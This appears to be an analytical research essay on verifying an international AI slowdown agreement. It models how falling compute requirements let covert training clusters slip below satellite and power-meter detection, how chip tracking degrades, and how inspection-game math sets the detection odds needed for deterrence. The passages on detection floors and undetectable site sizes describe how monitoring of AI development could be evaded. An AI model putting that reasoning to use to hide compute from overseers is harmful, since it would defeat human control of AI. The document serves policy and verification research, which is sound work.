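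Larger training runs explain another part of the measured progress, because the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the gains help mainly at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent progress would have been far smaller if training runs had stayed the same size. A hidden cluster that can't get new chips faces roughly that limit on its training runs.

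The cost of running agents has also fallen quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips and competition, which don't help a cluster with fixed hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes an estimate that excludes both, and it is still a threefold improvement each year.

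### How far an agreement would slow the fall

An agreement that only limits researchers' computing power may do little to slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the hardware their inventors used. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. The transformer's inventors used a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100, and a single H100 could repeat all the experiments in the original paper in a little over a day.

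That count gives every innovation the same weight, which probably makes caps look weaker than they are. Under a tight cap, researchers might still discover an innovation as important as the transformer, but nobody could run it at the scale where it would help most. The count also leaves out failed experiments and most of the later tests at large scale. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled every year. On that trend, it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. Such caps would do little to slow research on a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s.

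The other option is to restrict the research itself. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Few people can advance the frontier today, so other states might notice if a secret program recruited them. But these restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research, which they may already be starting to do. In July, METR (2026) wrote that there had been many credible claims of AI speeding up algorithmic progress, but that it was hard to tell by how much.

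A hidden project would also have less to copy. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China.

If algorithmic progress ran at half speed, the compute needed would fall 1.7-fold a year (the square root of 3) rather than threefold, and the crossing in the first example would take 4.2 years rather than 2.1. One critic of Plan A expected regulation to slow progress by a factor of two at most. If AI agents doubled the speed instead, the crossing would take about one year. A successful agreement might therefore only cancel out the effect of automation.

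### Why the floor moves too

More efficient chips increase the amount of computing that can go undetected, because satellites and electricity meters detect power use rather than computing. With recent servers, a detection floor of 10 megawatts corresponds to 12,500 H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second on 9 gigawatts, or 0.45 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, 10 megawatts would support about 22,000 H100-equivalents.

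If the floor rises by a factor of *g* each year, the crossing time becomes ln(*F* ÷ *D*) ÷ ln(*r* × *g*). A drop from 0.8 to 0.45 kilowatts over five years makes *g* about 1.12. In the first example, this shortens the crossing time from 2.1 years to 1.9 with a threefold yearly fall, and from 5.7 to 4.4 with a 1.5-fold yearly fall. Chip efficiency is therefore a much smaller problem than algorithms. Once tracking keeps new chips away from hidden sites, the hardware there also stays as efficient as it was when the agreement began, so the floor stops rising for this reason. A later agreement would start with more efficient chips already in hiding.

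Better sensors and analysis would let inspectors find smaller sites, but each improvement adds only a fixed amount of time. If the power a useful effort needs falls threefold each year, halving the smallest detectable size adds seven or eight months, and cutting it from 10 megawatts to 1 adds 2.1 years. To keep up for longer, inspectors would have to improve by a factor of three every year. After about four years they would need to find sites of 100 kilowatts, whose air conditioners look like those of an ordinary shop. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether a combination of methods could ever work at that size.

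### Whether the same capability stays dangerous

The formula also assumes that a capability that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when a small cluster can reach it. That is doubtful for some capabilities. An AI that finds software flaws does less harm if defenders have already used a better one to find and fix the same flaws. Biological weapons are a harder case, since vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to distribute than a software update. Epoch AI's essay raises the worry that soon after leading models can help novices make such weapons, novices will be able to afford to train such a model themselves.

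Suppose better defenses alone would double the computing needed to do serious harm each year, while better algorithms alone would cut it to a third. The requirement then falls only 1.5-fold a year, and the effort in the first example takes 5.7 years to become too small to find, instead of 2.1. If defenses improve faster than algorithms, the requirement rises and the effort never becomes too small to find.

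This reasoning doesn't fit automated AI research well, because the project can use its agents to build a more capable system, and defenses against the first system may not work against the next. For this reason, Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one.

The outcome then depends on what the other states' AI can do. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects in Plan A, so defenders would have better AI throughout. Under a full shutdown, defenders would be limited to the models they had when it began.

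### Counting chips when buildings can't be found

Tracking new chips should keep working after searches for buildings fail, because inspectors follow each chip individually, however few a violation requires. Koopmanschap and Barten see two ways a falling hardware requirement would still weaken tracking. A small stolen shipment could be enough for a violation, and a state might be able to use simpler chips, which it could perhaps make in a secret factory. They expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied, so the search for clusters would still fail before chip tracking did.

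Counting the chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave on the order of a million of the world's chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is ten times the 100,000 chips in the first example. The count also has to become more exact as the requirement falls. Inspectors have to locate 99.8% of today's stock to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips. If the requirement falls threefold each year, then in about two years they would have to locate 99.98%, the share calculated earlier.

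Hidden chips wear out, but usually too slowly to offset the fall in the number needed. If 8% fail each year, about half still work after eight years. If the number needed falls threefold each year, it will have fallen more than 6,000-fold by then. Chips would fail faster than the requirement fell only if it fell by less than about 8% a year, so an agreement would have to nearly stop algorithmic progress.

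### How long tracking stays feasible

Plan A's supporters accept that tracking will not work forever. An Astral Codex Ten post explains that once "academic-grade hardware" is enough to train a dangerous AI, states that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because any of them could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. By the post's estimate, this will become a pressing problem within a few decades. The post gives a shorter deadline for the 1.5% of chips that a state might hide from the start. The AI Futures Project calculates that those chips would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage, so Plan A aims to finish its work by about 2040.

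We can test "a few decades" with the crossing-time formula. If training a dangerous AI would take 1 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins, and a university could hide 100, the hardware needed would have to fall 10,000-fold before the training could be hidden there.

| Yearly fall in required computing | Years until 100 H100-equivalents are enough |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4 |
| 3-fold | 8 |
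| 3.2-fold (10-fold, with progress at half speed) | 8 |
| 1.7-fold (3-fold, with progress at half speed) | 17 |
| 1.4-fold | 27 |

For tracking to work for decades, the hardware needed for a useful covert effort must fall by about 1.6-fold a year or less, well below the central estimates of the current rate. Plan A is less demanding because its deal begins in 2029 and has to last only 11 years. If regulation halves the speed of progress, tracking lasts long enough if the requirement now falls threefold a year, but fails in about 2037 if it now falls tenfold. The plan's feasibility therefore depends heavily on a rate that researchers can't yet measure to within a factor of three.

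One commenter under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, because they believe scarce computing would slow algorithmic progress anyway. The commenter thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that a version built on computing limits would be easier to enforce. Such a version would also leave fewer chips to hide, because the 1.5% would come out of a smaller world stock.

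Other sceptics doubt that the requirement will fall smoothly. A single discovery could make modest hardware sufficient, and no value of *r* would have predicted it. Barnett expects tracking to become infeasible by the time one consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model, but warns that nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many. Governments might discover the limit only after passing it. Barnett therefore recommends that they start locating chips now and steer small buyers toward renting computing remotely, which keeps the hardware in a few large data centers. Collecting scattered chips later would be difficult, and reversing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible.

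## How likely detection must be to deter a violation

An agreement can hold even if inspectors might miss a hidden cluster, as long as governments think cheating isn't worth the risk. The necessary chance of detection depends on what a state would gain by succeeding and lose by getting caught.

### The basic condition

Let *G* be what a state gains if its covert effort succeeds and *L* what it loses if other states catch it, both compared with keeping to the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth

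(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

on average. Complying is worth zero by definition, so it is the better choice when

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this condition for arms control treaties and uses similar reasoning for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If the fare is €2 and the fine is €40, dodging the fare no longer saves money on average once inspectors check one trip in 20. A transport company sets its own fines, but the penalty for a state depends on what other governments decide to do after they find the violation.

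The table gives the overall chance of detection needed to deter a violation in three cases, and the constant yearly chance that would produce it.

| Stakes | Detection needed in total | Yearly, for a 3-year effort | Yearly, for a 5-year effort | Yearly, for a 14-year effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is four times the gain | 20% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Loss equals the gain | 50% | 21% | 13% | 5% |
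| Gain is nine times the loss | 90% | 54% | 37% | 15% |

The secret nuclear programs in Iraq and Syria suggest a detection chance of roughly 11% to 17% a year. At that rate, a five-year effort would come close to breaking even for a violator that stood to gain as much from success as it would lose if caught. A three-year effort would be worth trying, but a 14-year effort would not be unless the gain were far larger than the loss.

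Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of *p*. A state that overrates its ability to hide will cheat even if the real odds are against it. A detection method can't deter violators who don't know about it, though it may still catch them.

### How a decisive lead and fear of AI change the stakes

Advanced AI could make the gain from a violation unusually large. An essay in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, reports that participants in the race between the United States and China believe the winner will "rule the world". Winning might bring unassailable military dominance, and coming second could mean annihilation in a war. The essay calls such a race misguided, but a government that believes in the prize will still be tempted to commit a violation. If the gain is 99 times the worst penalty other states can impose, detection has to be 99% likely to deter a violation,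 and no published evidence supports odds that high.

A decisive lead could also reduce the loss from being caught, because other states may not dare to punish a country that already has one. If the only penalty is the end of the agreement, a state that expects to win an open race has little to lose. So an agreement that deters the country that is behind may not deter the leader.

A government that fears losing control of the AI it builds can be deterred by a lower chance of detection. Suppose success would be worth nine times what the government would lose if caught, but it sees a 40% chance of losing control and thinks that would be as bad as success would be good. Its expected gain if undetected falls from 9 to 1.8 times the loss from being caught, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 90% to 64%. If it sees a 50% chance of losing control, its expected gain is zero,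 so it has no reason to cheat even with no chance of detection.

One commenter in the online discussion of *AI 2040* made a similar argument: if governments were frightened enough to dismantle chip production, neither the United States nor China would want a covert project. Another replied that frightened governments would agree on a stricter limit and then be tempted to exceed it. I find the reply convincing for small violations, since going slightly past a strict limit adds little danger and might still bring an advantage. Fear should be a stronger deterrent to a project that is useful only if it reaches superintelligence.

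Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But even if both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race, either might prefer secretly winning to mutual restraint, so they would still need verification.

### Cheating because the other side might be cheating

A state may also start a covert effort because it fears that its rival has one. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues more generally that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

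The condition can include this fear. Let *s* be the chance that the rival has a covert effort that will succeed, and *H* the harm this success would do to a state that has no successful effort of its own. If a state's own success would protect it from that harm, its gain from cheating rises from *G* to *G* + *s* × *H*.

Suppose a state gains 1 from cheating undetected, loses 4 if it is caught, and suffers a harm of 10 if its rival cheats successfully and it does not. If the state does not suspect its rival, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating successfully, its gain from cheating rises to 4 and the chance of detection needed rises to 50%. If years of searching without a discovery lower that suspicion to 12%, the chance needed falls to 35%. Verification can therefore reduce cheating by reassuring honest states about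 their rivals, as well as by threatening to expose cheaters.

### Late warnings, doubtful evidence and false alarms

The basic condition assumes that every detection stops the project, but other states need time to respond. Suppose they need a year to stop a project after finding it. If the project takes five years, they must find it in the first four. With a 13% chance of detection each year, the chance of finding it in time is 43%, compared with 50% over all five years. That is no longer enough to deter a violation when the stakes are equal.

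Whoever finds the project must also convince other governments, and those governments must be willing to act. If inspectors have an 80% chance of finding it in time and a 75% chance of then convincing other governments, and there is a two-in-three chance that those governments then act, the violator faces only a 40% chance of consequences.

In 1983, American satellites revealed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses prohibited one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. The delay was tolerable because a single unfinished radar posed little immediate danger, but six years might be far too long for a covert AI project.

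If inspectors lower their standard of proof to act sooner, they will accuse more innocent states. Avenhaus includes this by giving a state that complies a chance α of a false accusation that costs it *f*. Complying is then worth less than zero, and the detection needed becomes

(*G* + α × *f*) ÷ (*G* + *L*).

With equal stakes, a 20% chance of a false accusation that is half as harmful to the accused as a true one raises the detection probability needed for deterrence from 50% to 55%. That increase is modest, but a false accusation could also end the agreement. If there is a 5% chance of that each year, an 11-year deal like the one in Plan A has a 43% chance of ending because of a false accusation.

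In Avenhaus' model, an inspector who expects the state to comply would rather not check, because checking can only produce false alarms. But if nobody checks, the state would rather cheat. Avenhaus' solution is for the inspector to announce in advance how sensitive the checks will be and credibly commit to that. The best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state still has no reason to cheat. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995), a survey of such models, calls this arrangement leadership because the inspector moves first and the state responds.

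### A small inspection game

Inspection games are mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch or deter someone who may break a rule. They began with work on the nuclear test ban. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written at the American research organization RAND, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret tests.

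The smallest nontrivial version has two months and one inspection. The state can violate the agreement once, in either month, and can see whether the inspector has already used the inspection. An undetected violation is worth 1 to the state, and a detected one is worth −1. The table shows what the state can expect from each choice in the first month.

| | State complies in month one | State violates in month one |
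|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in month one | +1, because it can safely violate in month two | −1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | 0, because the inspector will visit in month two | +1 |

The inspector has to choose the month at random, because the state would wait for the second month if the inspector always visited in the first, and would violate immediately if the inspector always saved the visit. If the inspector visits in month one with probability *x*, the state's expected gain is 1 − 2*x* from violating immediately and *x* from waiting. Both equal one-third when *x* is one-third. At any other *x*, one of the two options would gain the state more than that.

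von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of periods and inspections. With ten months and one inspection, the state's expected gain is 0.82. Five inspections reduce it to 0.20, but that is still more than zero. A heavier penalty helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the two-month game, a penalty of ten times the prize leaves an expected gain of one-twelfth.

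The state keeps this advantage because it can count the visits. If it couldn't tell whether the inspector had visited, one inspection in a random month would catch it half the time. Its expected gain would be zero, and any penalty larger than the prize would deter it. Avenhaus finds a similar benefit from unobserved inspections in a different game. For AI, this is a reason to announce how much inspection there will be but not when or where. It is also a reason to use methods such as intercepting communications, because the state can't easily tell when it is being watched.

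In von Stengel's model, the state can also violate several times, and the last violation may bring the largest reward, as when the state finally has enough diverted material for a nuclear bomb. The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many earlier violations succeeded, which is useful against covert research because inspectors can't see its progress.

Unlike the violations in these games, a hidden cluster is still there after an inspector misses it, so another of Avenhaus' models fits better. In that model, the violator gains more the longer it goes undetected, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds it. Without any other inspection, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter a violation. Ignoring false alarms, a perfect inspection in the middle of the year lowers that threshold to half a year's gain. If that inspection misses half of all violations,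 the penalty must exceed two-thirds of a year's gain, so a fairly mild penalty can be enough even when the extra inspection is imperfect.

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces how research on inspection games changed. Early work concentrated on the test ban. After 1968, researchers turned to the accounting of nuclear material, which required more statistics. From 1985, new treaties and the failures to stop secret programs in Iraq and North Korea led them to study how politics and technical verification affect each other.

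### Effective verification and the 1963 dispute

No inspector can prove that a large country contains no hidden cluster. Arms controllers faced the same difficulty and settled for a less demanding standard, which American officials came to call effective verification. Paul Nitze, a US arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that if the other side broke a treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to find out in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

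Inspectors can meet this standard even if they miss a cluster that is too small to matter, or find a slow project several years after it starts. But they need an agreed definition of what is significant, and estimates of the hardware needed for automated research differ by a factor of ten or more.

Negotiators also have to agree on how much risk to accept. In 1963, seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington wanted seven test-ban inspections a year, and Moscow offered three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls both numbers political judgments. That is mostly fair, although science narrowed the range. Washington had earlier asked for as many as 20 inspections, and lowered the number partly because better data showed fewer Soviet earthquakes that looked like explosions.

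The deterrence condition helps show why science couldn't settle the rest. Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year, inspectors chose which to investigate at random, and a visit always identified a nuclear test if there had been one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 7 | 14% | 55% |

If one secret test was enough to be useful, three inspections would deter it only if the loss from getting caught was at least about 16 times the gain from testing, and seven only if it was at least about six times the gain. If a useful program needed five tests, three inspections would require a loss of about 2.6 times the gain, while seven would be enough even if the loss was slightly smaller than the gain. The right number of inspections therefore depended on how much the Soviet Union valued testing and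 feared exposure.

Critics of the test ban also argued that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says this was a real possibility, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters emphasized how hard the method would be to carry out.

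### What Daley and Panda take from arms control

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. Access that would reassure one side could also reveal the other's secrets, such as how quickly it can mobilize its chips or where its military AI runs. Better AI analysis increases this risk because it can extract more from the same data. A government that fears spying will allow less access, so more uncertainty remains. Domestic opponents can use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. Raising the chance of detection can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

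Daley doesn't think anyone can escape this loop completely, but suggests two ways to slow it. The first is to design monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what they have collected. The second is for experts from both sides to test possible evasions together and agree on how serious they are, without publishing instructions for cheating. The second suggestion seems particularly useful for hidden clusters, because much of the reasoning about what satellites can miss still relies on a single study with four small data centers.

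*Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter article by Panda and James McKeon (2026), warns AI researchers against treating two kinds of nuclear verification as one. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian. Arms control verification lets states judge whether their treaty partners are complying. Some treaties allow very intrusive inspections, while the system for monitoring nuclear tests works entirely from a distance. An AI agreement would probably need both kinds, with IAEA-style checks for declared chips and something closer to arms control verification for hidden ones.

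Panda and McKeon also warn against planning around the worst case, though they concede this is hard to avoid with AI because the feared outcomes are so severe. If negotiators insist on ruling out every conceivable covert effort, the required detection probability approaches 100%, which no agreement can meet. Panda and McKeon expect the main obstacles to be political, as they have been for nuclear weapons, but still recommend doing the technical work before a political opportunity appears. This is good advice because, according to a history of verification from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, technical problems stay solved even though political progress can reverse almost overnight.

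Some of that joint work has begun. In November, American, Chinese and other researchers examined how to turn broad goals into claims that each side can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They caution that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### Responses to a violation

The threatened response matters as much as the chance of detection, and a milder response that is likely to be carried out can deter better than a severe one that is unlikely. Suppose a covert effort would be worth 1 to the violator. Sanctions would mean a loss of 2, and there is a 90% chance that other states would impose them if they detected the effort. War would mean a loss of 20, but there is only a 5% chance that it would follow detection. If either response would also end the project, sanctions deter the violation when detection is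 more than 37% likely, while the threat of war deters it only when detection is more than 95% likely.

Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or suspended access to each other's markets. These would let governments act on suspicion without committing to a confrontation. But a violator could use each step to gain time. Daley also warns that if governments find a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model, the discovery informs them but comes too late to serve as a warning.

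Governments could also apply stronger economic pressure by threatening to restrict trade with a violator. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the United States should be prepared to use the same threat to get a mutual agreement, because China won't accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. But trade restrictions hurt both sides and don't shut down the violator's chips. If the project would continue under the restrictions and its results are worth more than the lost trade, even certain detection won't deter the violation.

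The other parties could instead resume their own AI development. In Plan A they have about 200 times as many research chips as the covert project, so an early warning could let them stay ahead. This threat is fairly credible because carrying it out would serve their interests. But doing so would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and after a full shutdown they might first have to rebuild their chip industry.

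The most aggressive proposals involve sabotage or military force. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by Jacob Stokes of CNAS on what the United States could do if China were about to reach artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level) first. Stokes discusses physical infiltration, cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He is writing about a race rather than treaty enforcement, but a government that found a hidden cluster would have the same options.

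A cyberattack needs a way into the hidden cluster's computers, and the damage may be temporary. Bombing requires knowing where the chips are, which is difficult if the state has scattered them. It also can't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, and the state could replace lost chips with ones taken from its own companies. Past strikes on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Israel's 2007 strike ended Syria's reactor project, but after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded its secret weapons effort. Attacking China, Russia or the United States could start a far worse war because, unlike Syria and Iraq, they have nuclear weapons. A violator might therefore reasonably doubt that anyone would take the risk.

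### Whether moderate odds are enough

Supporters of Plan A think imperfect detection can work because a hidden project would be too slow to overtake the declared companies. Astral Codex Ten argues that the deal is worthwhile even if China cheats as hard as it can, so the plan depends less on deterrence than the basic condition suggests.

AI Frontiers is optimistic for a different reason. It expects that inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware would make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for declared data centers but less reassuring for hidden clusters, because inspectors have to find a cluster before they can question its staff or examine its hardware.

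NIPP (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects arms control for AI. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it. Part of this objection is weak, because chips can be counted even if AI capabilities can't. But it does give good reason to expect governments to resist strict limits on chips, which they also want for their economies and armed forces.

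Daley doubts that the leading state would have much reason to accept monitoring if a large enough lead is lasting and decisive, and better detection would not change that. If both sides expect any lead to be temporary, early warning is valuable to both, so an agreement is more plausible.

Much of this disagreement is over how long a covert effort would take. If the annual chance of detection is 15%, a 14-year project has a 90% chance of being caught, which is enough to deter a state unless the gain from success is almost nine times the loss from getting caught. A three-year project, perhaps one that started with stolen weights, has a 39% chance, which is enough only if the loss is at least 1.6 times the gain. If half of all projects are undetectable, as in one of the earlier examples, a state that can't tell which half its own is in faces at most a 50% chance of being caught, however long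 the project lasts.
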